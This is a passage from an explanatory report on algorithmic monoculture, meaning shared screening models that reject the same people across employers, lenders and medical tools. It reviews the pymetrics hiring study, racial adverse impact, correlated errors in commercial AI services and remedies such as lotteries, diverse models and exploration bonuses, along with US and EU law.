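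None of the 939 applicants failed every model. The least successful applicant passed 52 models, or 11%. Many people whom pymetrics rejected everywhere they applied would therefore have passed elsewhere.

Since nobody applies to 495 positions, the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. They started with the models that had scored each person, then added every model that shared an applicant with one of those. For example, if Ana applied only to a bank, and another of the bank's applicants also applied to an insurer, Ana's set would include the insurer's model. The average set grew from 1.23 models to 145. The researchers then drew models at random from each person's set. The share of people who failed on every model drawn fell below 0.1% at 25 models, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

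By this measure, 25 applications to pymetrics positions gave the same protection as ten independent ones. The figure of 25 is uncertain because 0.1% of 939 people is less than one person, so it depends on how a few applicants did in repeated random draws. It is also an average, and the applicant who passed only 52 of the 495 models would have about a 33% chance of failing all ten models in a random draw of ten, and about a 6% chance of failing all 25 in a draw of 25.

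Over four years, only 19 people applied to 20 or more pymetrics positions. Applicants could also try employers that did not use pymetrics, which the simulation leaves out. The study is therefore evidence that applicants had fewer separate chances because employers shared a vendor, but not that this shut anyone out of employment.

### The comparison with fictitious applicants

Bommasani and colleagues argue that the excess of systemic failures may be distinctive of centralised algorithmic screening. They base this on a comparison with *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), for which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications from fictitious applicants to 108 companies and recorded which ones led to contact within 30 days. The applicants failed at every company they applied to about as often as would be expected if the companies' decisions were independent.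 Some of the companies may have used screening algorithms, but probably from different vendors.

Kline and colleagues designed the experiment to detect discrimination, and that design made the results very likely to match what independence would predict. They rarely sent an identical CV to two jobs, so Bommasani and colleagues treated applications as coming from one person if they had the same name, race, sex, age group, degree status, clubs and pronouns. Most of these details had little or no effect on employers. A two-year degree made no detectable difference, and neither did the choice of name among applicants of the same race and sex.

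Race affected whether employers contacted applicants, but too little to produce much overlap in rejections. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. If every decision were otherwise independent, that gap would raise the share of people who fail all ten times only from 6.39% to 6.44%.

Kline and colleagues also removed one of the main ways a shared vendor could reject the same person repeatedly. When an employer required a personality test or other assessment, the researchers filled in answers that would pass. Their data therefore included no one like Kyle Behm, a real applicant who failed the same kind of test at one company after another.

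| | Pymetrics data | Kline and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Real people with different abilities | Fictitious people with similar qualifications |
| Assessments | Game results determined the outcome | Researchers supplied passing answers |
| Several applications by one person to the same employer | Possible | Ruled out, since no name went to a company twice |
| Successful outcome | A recommendation (58% of applications) | Contact from the employer (24%) |
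| People with exactly ten applications | 522 | 124 |
| Share of them who failed everywhere | 4%, above the baseline | 3.2%, against a baseline of 6.4% |

The comparison shows that the baseline formula works when applicants are almost interchangeable, but it doesn't show how often every employer would reject the same real applicant if employers used unrelated screens.

The pymetrics records might allow a sharper test, because some people applied twice with the same game results while others replayed the games before applying again. If comparable applicants failed both times more often when pymetrics reused their results, that would be better evidence that reuse causes repeated rejection.

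### Racial gaps at particular positions

The study also looked for adverse impact, which in US employment law means that a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most selected group's, by a statistically significant margin. With all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants is 90% of the rate for white applicants, so the combined figures show no adverse impact. Pymetrics' researchers had reached the same conclusion from combined data.

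The result changed when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately:

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
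| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary of their study, gives 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but in the study they are shares of applications.

Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the 82 positions, so 11,513 extra recommendations would have raised their success rate there by about 29 percentage points. Chance probably explains few of these cases. When researchers test hundreds of positions, some will appear biased by luck, so the study used a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. Without it, 136 positions would have shown adverse impact against Black applicants.

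Combined data can hide such gaps when opposite patterns cancel out. Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The study's figures suggest that dilution mattered more than cancellation. Only four of 877 positions showed adverse impact against white applicants, which leaves few that could have favoured other groups strongly enough to offset the gaps elsewhere.

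Dilution requires only that most positions have small gaps. Suppose a vendor recommends 60% of white applicants at every position. It recommends 58% of Black applicants at the positions that receive three quarters of their applications, and 32% at the rest. The Black rate at the rest is just over half the white rate, but across all positions it is 51.5%, or 86% of the white rate, which passes the four-fifths test.

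Sex alone made little difference. Seventeen positions showed adverse impact against women and one against men. But in comparisons that combined race and sex, 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against Black men.

Pymetrics never gave its models an applicant's race, and it tried to remove bias from each model before use. Outside researchers it funded had confirmed that seven models met a limit on adverse impact during training. A model that meets the limit on its training data can still fail it when different people apply. In *Q&A* (Smith, 2026), Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. For example, someone living in poverty may approach a game about risk differently from someone who has always had enough to eat. Bana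 added that the employees who served as examples were probably not very diverse. She stressed that the study has no causal evidence for either explanation.

Only 40% of applicants reported their race, and the study left out positions where too few did. Bommasani and colleagues therefore think they underestimated the total adverse impact. They also cannot say whether the gaps were illegal, because an employer may be able to defend a test that the job requires.

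The racial findings are weaker evidence about monoculture than about bias. Kathleen Creel, another author, said that when one vendor dominates, its "quirks or shortfalls" can spread across a whole sector (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*). But if all of pymetrics' models had shared a strong bias against Black applicants, it should have appeared at most positions, and it appeared at about one in nine. That fits better with biases specific to certain models or to certain employers' choices of example employees. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

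The study also does not show that the software made hiring more biased than it would otherwise have been, although Stanford HAI's summary states that such tools "increase racial bias". Showing this would require data on how the same employers treated similar applicants without pymetrics. Kline and colleagues estimate that employers discriminated against Black names in at least 7% of the jobs in their experiment. Their figure measures how employers respond to a name when qualifications are similar, so it is not directly comparable with the 10.6% of pymetrics positions. They also found that racial gaps varied little between the outside companies that ran employers' hiring websites, and concluded that screening algorithms were unlikely to explain the differences between employers.

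### From a recommendation to a job

The study recorded recommendations, not interviews or hires. If recruiters sometimes considered people whom pymetrics had not recommended, fewer applicants failed everywhere than the study recorded. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on smaller applicant pools in which recruiters short-listed between 18% and 31% of people in the bottom half of a ranking. If recruiters had reconsidered a random 20% of the applications that pymetrics did not recommend, the share of people with ten applications who failed all ten would fall from 4% to about 0.4%, and the share of people with four who failed all four would fall from 10% to about 4%. Recruiters with 2,404 applications probably reconsidered far less than 20% of those not recommended.

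A recommendation from pymetrics was also unlikely to lead to a job. For a position of average size, pymetrics would recommend about 1,400 people, and the employer would have to reject nearly all of them. Some of the people who failed the screen everywhere they applied might have passed a different vendor's screen and then lost to stronger candidates. The study's figures are therefore consistent with Hedden and Raghavan's argument that sharing an algorithm mostly changes who goes without a job. To test that argument, researchers would need to know who was eventually hired, including by employers that did not use pymetrics.

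The study is also limited evidence of how employers that share a foundation model would treat the same applicants. Its data end in December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pymetrics' classifiers gave identical results each time, so applicants could not benefit from random variation as they might with a language model. The closest parallel is with vendors that train small classifiers on the outputs of one foundation model, since in both cases separate classifiers use the same description of an applicant. But pymetrics' description was a set of game results. A language model's representation of a CV contains different information, and classifiers trained on it may agree more or less than pymetrics' did.

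### Commercial services that fail on the same inputs

Earlier evidence comes from services that companies rent to label text, images and speech. Toups and colleagues used an audit that had tested such services on 11 standard datasets every year from 2020 to 2022. The tasks were judging whether a text is positive or negative, recognising emotions in faces, and recognising spoken commands. For each task, the audit compared three services from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Baidu.

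In all 11 datasets, the three services failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On a set of spoken digits, their error rates were 22%, 26% and 47%. All three failed on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with the 2.7% expected from independent errors. If the most accurate service misrecognised a customer's speech, the other two would therefore usually have misrecognised it too.

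The services improved over time, but they improved little on the inputs that all three got wrong. Toups and colleagues examined every case in which a service's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point in a year. On average, inputs that both rivals also got wrong made up 27% of the mistakes the service could have corrected, but only about 10% of its improvement. For example, Amazon's service made 303 fewer mistakes on a set of reviews in 2021 than in 2020. It corrected 78 mistakes that both rivals also made, but it made 78 new ones that they also made, so the number of shared failures did not fall.

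Part of the explanation may be that some inputs are hard for any system. But to reproduce the results with independent services, Toups and colleagues had to assume that about a quarter of the inputs were roughly 3.5 times as likely as average to cause an error, an assumption they considered extreme. All three services also failed on some photographs of faces that nearly every human labeller had classified the same way. The companies revealed too little about their systems for the researchers to test whether shared data or components were responsible.

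These failures are labelling mistakes, and the audit did not follow the people affected. It therefore supports only the claim that customers cannot count on a rival's service to work where the first one fails, which is narrower than the claim the pymetrics study supports.

### Skin lesions and medical scans

Toups and colleagues also compared two well-known dermatology models with two dermatologists. Each judged whether the skin lesions in 656 photographs were malignant, and biopsies supplied the correct answers. Both pairs misjudged the same photographs more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and this excess was larger for the dermatologists. Replacing a shared model with separate human experts would not necessarily give patients independent opinions.

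For the darkest skin, both models failed 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their failures were independent, while for the lightest skin the rate was 1.5 points lower than independence would predict. A second model therefore helped patients with dark skin less than those with light skin. The dermatologists showed no significant difference of this kind, although earlier research on the same photographs had found that both people and models were less accurate on dark skin.

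The difficulty of the photographs seems to explain much of the overlap in the models' failures. On photographs that both dermatologists judged correctly, the models failed together no more often than chance predicts. The shared failures beyond that rate occurred on photographs that at least one dermatologist got wrong. These results come from only two models and two dermatologists, so they may not hold for others.

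Recent studies of hospital software give mixed evidence. *Identifying a Critical Blind Spot* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial products that look for lung nodules, small growths that may be early cancers. The products, from United Imaging and GE, used different designs. Each analysed scans of 150 patients, all of whom had a nodule that three experienced radiologists had confirmed. One product missed 19 nodules and the other 22.

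Most of the nodules that each product missed were faint, cloudy and of about the same density, which suggests a common weakness. Liang and colleagues do not report how many patients had a nodule that both products missed. The number would be about three if the misses were unrelated and 19 if they overlapped completely. Faint nodules are hard to distinguish from the surrounding lung, so the products could have the same weakness without sharing any data or code. Missing one is not always harmful, since many of the smallest never grow.

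Other products differ much more. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, tested three products that detect bleeding in the brain, using emergency scans of 3,902 patients at a Stockholm hospital. Of the 176 patients with confirmed bleeding, one product missed 68, another missed 64, and the third, made by Aidoc, missed 17. All three therefore missed the same patient in at most 17 cases, and Aidoc's product could have corrected most of the other two products' misses.

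All three products did worse on the bleeds that radiologists had missed, where patients most needed a second opinion. The radiologists who first read the scans missed 24 bleeds. Aidoc's product found 71% of these, compared with 90% of all bleeds. The other two found 13% each, compared with 61% and 64% of all bleeds.

The study could not count patients whose bleeds all five readers (three products and two radiologists) missed. Järlevi and colleagues reviewed a scan again only if at least one reader had flagged it or the results were inconclusive, and they classed the other 3,517 scans as healthy. The study would therefore have recorded a bleed that all five missed as five correct answers. Researchers would need other evidence, such as later scans or medical records, to find these patients.

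### Credit and housing

Credit would be a particularly useful test because refusing one borrower does not necessarily free up money for another, but recent studies still tend to cover one lender at a time. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) examines 125,345 applications for three-year personal loans that an American online lending platform received between 2021 and 2023. The platform judged applicants with its own model, and because lenders may not collect data on race, it estimated race from names and addresses. The dataset includes refusals as well as approvals, so researchers can use it to study how one model treats different groups, but not whether the people it refused were able to borrow elsewhere.

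No study since 2025 appears to follow the same tenants across several landlords' screening systems. Without one, nobody can say how often a low score from a tenant-screening company leads every landlord a person approaches to refuse them, or whether those landlords leave homes empty as a result.

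## Ways to make decisions differ, and what they cost

When a shared model wrongly rejects an applicant, only one employer needs to decide differently for that person to get a job. Employers could vary their decisions by making some at random, using different models, or learning more about applicants before rejecting them. Random decisions cost little to arrange, but they let in unsuitable applicants as readily as suitable ones. Employers can use new information to tell the two apart, but collecting it costs money.

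### Drawing lots

Suppose ten employers share a model, and each passes a random 10% of the applicants the model rejects. If each employer draws lots separately, a rejected applicant's chance of failing all ten screens is 0.9^10, or about 35%, instead of 100%. If the model rejects 50,000 of 100,000 applicants, about 17,400 still fail everywhere. The draws have to be separate, because if the vendor drew lots once and sent every employer the same result, 45,000 would fail everywhere.

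An employer with room for only 50,000 people at the next stage has to drop 5,000 whom the model favoured to make room for the 5,000 it admits by lottery. If employers also choose whom to drop at random, each favoured applicant is rejected at one screen in ten on average and has almost no chance of being rejected at all ten. At the screening stage, the lottery takes a few chances from people who had many and gives them to people who had none. Creel's contractualist argument supports this kind of trade.

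Lotteries are harder to defend for jobs, because a person who loses a job to one may have no other. Swapping one applicant for another is easiest to defend when the employer cannot tell them apart, as with Juan and Alice, and hardest when the person displaced is clearly better at the work. A lottery among everyone the model rejects would displace many people who are clearly better than their replacements. If 80% of the people the model passes are suitable, and 20% of those it rejects, replacing a random tenth of the first group with random picks from the second lowers the suitable share from 80% to 74%.

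Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, look for lotteries with smaller drawbacks. They start from Broome's theory of fairness, in which a chance at a scarce good is a "surrogate satisfaction" of a person's claim to it, and stronger claims bring better chances. In the simplest lottery of this kind, the employer fills one place at a time, and an applicant's chance of getting the next place is the strength of her claim divided by the sum of the remaining applicants' claims, including her own. Applicants with claims of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 would have chances of 45%, 30% and 25% of getting the first place.

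The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that such a lottery can produce very unfair results. Jain, Creel and Wilson adapt his objection to two patients who need the same kidney, one with a 99% chance of surviving and the other with a 1% chance. Few people would think it fair if the second patient won the draw. The three therefore also propose a partial lottery, which gives some places to the strongest claimants and allocates the rest by lot among people near the cut-off. With 1,000 applicants and 250 places, the top 125 might get places and the next 250 might draw lots for the other 125.

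If three employers share that ranking and hold separate draws with even chances, the number of people rejected by every employer falls from 750 to about 656. With ten employers it falls to 625, the minimum, because the bottom 625 never enter the draw. In simulations with normally distributed claims and at least three decision-makers, Jain, Creel and Wilson found that partial lotteries could cut systemic exclusion by more than 20% while lowering expected utility (the expected share of places that go to suitable people) by about 2%.

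The researchers also tested lotteries on Swiss unemployment records from 2003. The aim was to give scarce job-search and training places to people who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. When models picked the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, about 63% of those picked did stay unemployed that long. Drawing lots for half of the places, among people near the cut-off, lowered this success rate by only 0.8%. The drop was small partly because the predictions were weak. Among the people used to test the models, none of whom had received assistance, 44% stayed unemployed for at least a year, so even picking at random would have been right 44% of the time.

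Another version uses disagreement between models to decide who enters the draw. Jain, Creel and Wilson trained 11 models, each on a different half of the training data. If all 11 put someone in the top quarter, that person got a place. If only some did, the person entered a draw, with better odds the more models had chosen them. For one type of model, lots decided 32% of the places, and the success rate fell from 64.3% to 64.1%. Applying the same amount of randomness near the cut-off instead lowered it to 63.7%.

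Neither version helps an applicant whom every model confidently misjudges. Jain, Creel and Wilson tested a separate lottery for people with unusual records, about whom the training data contain little evidence. The lottery covered a fifth of the population but only 1% to 3% of the places, so each person in it had roughly a 1% to 4% chance of getting a place.

Judges disagree with one another and even with their own past decisions, but Jain, Creel and Wilson reject this inconsistency as a substitute for deliberate randomisation because prejudice concentrates people's bad decisions on the same groups. They also oppose lotteries in criminal justice, where defendants do not compete for a limited number of acquittals and each is owed a judgement on the facts.

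Lotteries address the critics' complaint that some applicants never have a chance. They do little about lost information, because a draw reveals nothing about the winner, though the interview that follows may.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

An employer can make different decisions from others that share a model, without choosing worse people, if it uses a different model that is just as accurate. Black, Raghavan and Barocas explain in *Model Multiplicity* (2022) why such models are common. A developer has to choose the features, training records, model type and starting random numbers, and many combinations of these choices give the same accuracy but different decisions about individuals. Black and colleagues call this a "natural bulwark" against monoculture in lending, since lenders that all pursue accuracy may still end up with different models.

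Higher accuracy can bring more disagreement between models, because complex models often fit the data better but are also more sensitive to small changes in training. Black and colleagues prove that models must converge as they approach the best possible predictor, but they argue that real models are far from it. Their argument concerns models that a developer trains for one task. Among large language models, by contrast, the more accurate ones have tended to share more of their mistakes.

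This protection also fails if the lenders all buy the same finished model. The vendor would then have to keep several equally accurate models and give different ones to different clients, perhaps at random, as Creel and Hellman suggested. Suppose one model wrongly rejects Juan, another wrongly rejects Alice, and ten employers each receive one of the two at random. The chance that all ten reject Juan is 1 in 1,024, and no employer loses any accuracy. The vendor must pay to build, test and maintain the second model.

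Multiplicity means that equally accurate models can reach different decisions about the same person, so someone who is refused a loan can ask why the lender did not use a model that would have approved it. Some researchers remove the disagreement by combining the models or by withholding a decision about people on whom they conflict. Combining them makes one lender's decisions less arbitrary, but if every lender used the same combination, there would still be a monoculture.

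Equally accurate models may also disagree too little to help. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, sampled such models in a healthcare case study and found that the same people still tended to miss out. The paper compares the selections that models produce with all those that would serve the decision-maker equally well. Suppose ten people compete for five places, six are qualified, and the chosen five include four of the six. Sixty different selections would give that result, but two models can produce at most two of them.

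*Allocation Multiplicity* gives three reasons for the shortfall. First, when models are complex, researchers can only sample the equally good ones. Second, decision-makers take the top scorers from whichever model they use, which ignores many other good selections. Third, flaws in the data can make every accurate model treat some qualified people as risky, and sampling more models would not correct this. If the few Williams College graduates in the training data all did badly at work, most models that fit the data well and take account of college will give the next Williams graduate a lower score.

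A second model trained on the same records adds no new facts about an applicant, but it can weigh the same facts differently. Its decision still depends on the applicant's qualifications, so it loses less accuracy than a lottery would. Using a second model mainly answers the critics' objections, but it also recovers some lost information if the two models' mistakes are partly independent.

### Training models to make different mistakes

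Choosing at random among accurate models does not control whether their mistakes overlap. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen and colleagues try to reduce this overlap directly. They ask how a vendor with one dataset could train *k* models, one for each employer, that are all accurate but rarely all wrong about the same person. They call it a conjunctive error when all *k* models are wrong about the same person.

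The benchmark is *k* models, each trained on a separate sample. If a model trained on a fresh sample misjudges a particular applicant with probability *q*, all *k* misjudge her with probability *q* to the power *k*. When *q* is 5% and there are ten employers, the chance that all ten misjudge her is about 1 in 10 trillion, compared with 5% if they share one model.

A vendor can imitate the benchmark by splitting its data in half and training a separate model on each half. Suppose it has 2*n* records and some model of the type it uses would make no mistakes. Cohen and colleagues apply an earlier theorem to show that the average chance of both models misjudging the same person is at most of the order of *d*/*n*, where *d* measures how complex the models can be. The error of a single model trained on all the records can be larger, of the order of (*d*/*n*) × log(*n*/*d*). Splitting the data may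 therefore leave fewer people with two rejections than giving both employers the best single model. The drawback for each employer is that its model has learned from half as many records.

The vendor could instead train on all the data *k* times, with a fresh random seed for each run. The proof that this works has four steps:

1. Assume that the training method is stable in a particular sense. If the seed stays fixed and only the sample changes, the two resulting models agree about any given person with probability at least 1 − *ρ*. Each seed then has a usual verdict on her.
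2. A seed whose usual verdict is wrong misjudges her on more than half of all samples. If her overall risk *q* is below one half, such seeds can make up at most 2*q* of the total.
3. With probability at least 1 − √*ρ*, the vendor's dataset is one on which no more than a fraction √*ρ* of seeds depart from their usual verdicts.
4. On such a dataset, each run misjudges her with probability at most 2*q* + √*ρ*, and all *k* runs do so with probability at most (2*q* + √*ρ*) to the power *k*.

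The last figure shrinks very quickly. If *q* is 5% and *ρ* is 1%, each run has at most a 20% risk of misjudging her, and ten runs all do so at most about once in 10 million. But step 3 allows up to 10% of datasets to fall outside the guarantee, and on one of those all ten models might reject her. Since a single shared model would misjudge her only 5% of the time, the guarantee does not usefully limit her total risk at these values. Lowering *ρ* to 0.01% would reduce the unprotected share to 1%, but the minimum amount of data grows roughly with 1/*ρ*², so the vendor might need several thousand times as many records. Cohen and colleagues accept that separate samples are more practical unless the vendor needs a stable method for some other reason. With separate samples, ten employers would need only ten times the data.

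The paper by Cohen and colleagues is purely theoretical, so it gives no figures for how far either method would reduce repeated rejections among real applicants. They also assume that the training labels are correct. If the employee ratings are prejudiced in the same way throughout the data, splitting the records will not remove the prejudice.

When vendors build on the same base model, repeating the fine-tuning with new random seeds does not generally repair a blind spot in that model. Suppose one base model in ten has a blind spot that makes any system built on it reject a certain applicant 90% of the time, while systems built on the other nine reject her 1% of the time. If ten vendors independently fine-tune the same base model, the chance that all ten reject her is about 3.5%. If each vendor used its own independently trained base model, the chance would be about 1 in 11 billion.

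### Interviewing people the model is unsure about

An exploration bonus raises the scores of applicants about whom the model has little evidence. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested one on a Fortune 500 company's records of applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. It compared the company's recruiters with two algorithms that estimated each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed. The standard algorithm chose the applicants with the highest estimates. The exploring algorithm chose those whose chance could plausibly be highest. If one applicant's estimate is 30%, give or take 2 points, and another's is 28%, give or take 10, the standard algorithm chooses the first and the exploring algorithm chooses the second, whose chance could be as high as 38%. Both algorithms added the results of interviews to their data before the next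 round.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Interviewees hired | Interviews needed for 100 hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% | 1,000 |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 32% | about 310 |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% | about 370 |

With exploration, the company needed about 60 more interviews per 100 hires than with the standard algorithm, but about 630 fewer than with its recruiters. An exploring algorithm that was not given applicants' race, ethnicity or sex still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

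The hiring rates are estimates, since nobody knows whether people the company never interviewed would have been hired. Li and colleagues inferred those outcomes from similar applicants who did get interviews. This is reasonable if the recruiters saw little beyond the CV, and two other checks also ranked the algorithms above the recruiters. One check relied on the company's random assignment of applicants to screeners. People who got past strict screeners did no better afterwards than people who got past lenient ones, which suggests that the screeners were not spotting hidden talent. A hire is also a rough sign of ability, because it reflects the company's own judgement at interview. Performance ratings and promotions were available for a small subset of workers, and the algorithms' scores appeared to predict these outcomes better than a model that imitated the recruiters.

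Unlike a lottery, exploration directs interviews to the candidates from whom the model can learn the most. If Williams graduates are rare in the data, a few interviews could show that the model was wrong about them, and later graduates would benefit. In their 2020 working paper, Li and colleagues also simulated changes in applicants' hiring potential over time and found that exploring algorithms learned about the changes more effectively. The bonus therefore directly addresses the concern about candidates whom nobody tries again.

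The bonus is a weaker answer to systemic exclusion. The study covered only one company. If ten employers shared its algorithm and data, they would all give the bonus to the same people, and they would all pass over an applicant whose low score the model wrongly treats as certain.

### Post-training data, suppliers and sources

Bone and colleagues found that post-training made models from ten developers agree more. They suggest that firms create their own post-training data instead of relying on common public sets, but they did not test this. It could weaken shared biases such as the penalty for older candidates. However, they attribute most of the added agreement to better judgement of qualifications, which no employer would want to lose. In Olmo, the training stage that most improved selection on qualifications also increased the age penalty, so a firm using its own examples might lose the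 improvement along with the penalty.

Writing such examples takes expert time, and an employer that rents a finished product would need its vendor or the base model's developer to do it. The examples would also add information only about what the employer wants, not about the applicant.

An organisation can change supplier without anyone else's cooperation, but models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Changing the information a model uses may matter more than changing who built it. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an example of two firms whose AI screeners can each use one source of information about applicants. The sources are equally informative, so a firm hiring alone would learn as much from either. When both screeners use the same source, 69% of the people each firm hires are highly productive. The firms do better if the screeners use different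 sources, because each then has evidence that the other lacks. For instance, one employer could use work samples while its rival uses a test, even if both rely on the same language model.

### A second look or a second test

An employer can also offer rejected applicants another route, such as a human review or a retest. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Pluralism* that relying on one test across a society magnifies that test's flaws, so people need several kinds of assessment as well as several employers.

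A second review is more likely to help if the reviewer has new evidence, for example from speaking to the applicant or seeing her work. A recruiter who rereads the CV sees only the evidence the model used, and is usually in a hurry. Li and colleagues cite a study of hiring for software engineers in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each CV. At that speed, a recruiter could reread every application that pymetrics did not recommend for an average position, about 1,000 of them, in just under nine hours. That is feasible, but the recruiters in Li and colleagues' own data had almost no success at picking out the people the company later hired.

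The same applies to retests. Suppose 1,000 people take a test, half of them are suitable, and the test misjudges 10% of each half. It fails 50 suitable people and 450 unsuitable ones. If all 500 take a second test that is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, 45 of the suitable people and 45 of the unsuitable ones pass. The employer has paid for 500 more tests, and the suitable share of those who pass has fallen from 90% to 84%, but only five suitable people now fail both tests. If the original mistakes had a lasting cause, repeating the same test would achieve very little, so Kyle Behm would have needed a different kind of test.

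Employers can limit the expense by choosing carefully who gets the second look. *Making the Cut* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2019) treats hiring as a series of stages, from CV screening to phone interviews to visits, each more informative and more expensive than the last. Its algorithms decide which applicants to examine further. In simulations with data from one of the largest American graduate programmes in computer science, the algorithms either chose better candidates than the programme's existing process or spent less. But they were designed to serve the selecting organisation, so an applicant whom the first stage badly underrates might still never reach the second.

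When a rejected applicant has a second route that uses new evidence, the applicant gets a real chance and the employer learns something the shared score left out. This addresses the concerns of both the critics and those who worry about lost information.

### Who has a reason to act

These remedies don't create jobs, so someone who holds the fixed-places view would value them only for improving who gets hired, or for filling vacancies that would otherwise stay empty because employers pursue the same candidates. Most also depend on someone who may gain little from them.

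| Remedy | What it adds | Who would have to act | What one deployer gains by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Noise | Each deployer, or a vendor that draws separately for each client | Usually nothing, and its choices get slightly worse |
| Equally accurate models | Another reading of the same facts | The vendor, or deployers that build their own models | Little, but it loses no accuracy |
| Monoculture-robust training | Different mistakes from the same data | The vendor | Nothing directly, and its model may be less accurate |
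| Exploration bonus | New evidence about unfamiliar applicants | The vendor or a large deployer | Better choices later, if it hires often |
| Own post-training data | A different standard of judgement | The vendor or model developer | A closer fit to its needs, if the data are good |
| New supplier | Another reading, often a similar one | One deployer | Depends on the new model's accuracy |
| Review or retest with new evidence | New evidence about the applicant | One deployer | Good candidates whom its rivals missed |

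The two-firm example from Kleinberg and Raghavan's model shows why a deployer might choose not to diversify on its own. If one firm goes back to its own evaluator while its rival keeps using the shared ranking, the first firm hires slightly worse people on average and the rival hires better ones.

Hedden and Raghavan are more optimistic, because they expect firms to look for information that their competitors lack. They think a monoculture can last only if it is so accurate that a newcomer with a new algorithm would gain little advantage. They compare hiring to drug discovery. Pharmaceutical companies might all use one algorithm to rank compounds, but only one company can patent a given compound, so the others have reason to look further down the list.

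Competition for candidates can also give employers a reason to choose differently from one another. In an example based on the model of Baek and colleagues, an applicant has a 90% chance of passing an interview and would pass either all firms' interviews or none. If three firms interview her, each has a 30% chance of hiring her. An applicant with only a 50% chance of passing, whom no other firm is interviewing, gives any of them a better chance of a hire. When there are many firms with few interviews each, firms that reason this way fill almost as many jobs as a central planner could. Applicants with middling scores then get interviews because seeing them is in employers' interest, so no one has to persuade employers to be fair.

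This depends on the platform telling firms where their rivals are looking. Baek and colleagues cite several empirical studies in which showing people how much competition they faced made a market work better. But in hiring, this information would help only the applicants just below the top of the shared ranking. An employer would face little competition for someone the model wrongly places near the bottom, but her score gives the employer no reason to interview her.

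## What audits and laws can detect

An employer can check its own records for bias, but those records don't show whether other employers rejected the same people. Regulators mostly can't see this either, because the rules they enforce cover one employer, one product or one protected group at a time. Even if an audit finds that men and women pass at equal rates at every employer, the same individuals may be rejected by all of them.

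### Title VII and the four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits American employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also covers disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice puts one of these groups at a disadvantage. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law, uses the four-fifths rule to help decide which cases to investigate. The rule compares groups' selection rates for one job at one employer. If every employer rejects an applicant because of her college, she has no claim under Title VII, since graduates of one college are not a protected group.

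Federal statistics would not expose the pattern either. The EEOC collects annual figures on the race and sex of employees at companies with at least 100 staff. Bommasani and colleagues (2026) point out that these figures are aggregated and anonymised, so nobody can use them to track a person across employers. The figures also leave out applicants whom employers rejected.

Federal enforcement has also weakened. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, directs agencies to cease all enforcement based on disparate impact, according to a law firm's summary, Pinto Brown's *Federal Court Grants Class Certification in Workday AI Case*. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that federal officials argued in a June 2026 memo that such enforcement contradicts Title VII. Neither the order nor the memo repeals Title VII, so applicants can still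 sue. Some states have instead strengthened protections. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

### Pooled audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares results by sex and race. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day. But Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that the law has had little effect, partly because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them.

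The city's guidance lets a vendor give the auditor records from many employers, and its worked example appears to merge them into one table. Merging can hide adverse impact at particular positions, as it did with the pymetrics data. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors test each position separately. That would detect more cases of adverse impact, but it requires many applicants per position. Fewer than half of the pymetrics positions had enough data to test for adverse impact against Black applicants.

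A vendor's pooled records may also contain one person's results at several employers, which a test for systemic rejection needs. Auditors discard this information when they add up results by group. If the vendor kept a code for each applicant, auditors could count the people whom every client had rejected, though the count would cover only that vendor's clients.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Providers will have to manage the systems' risks, check training data for possible bias, and monitor performance after sale. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

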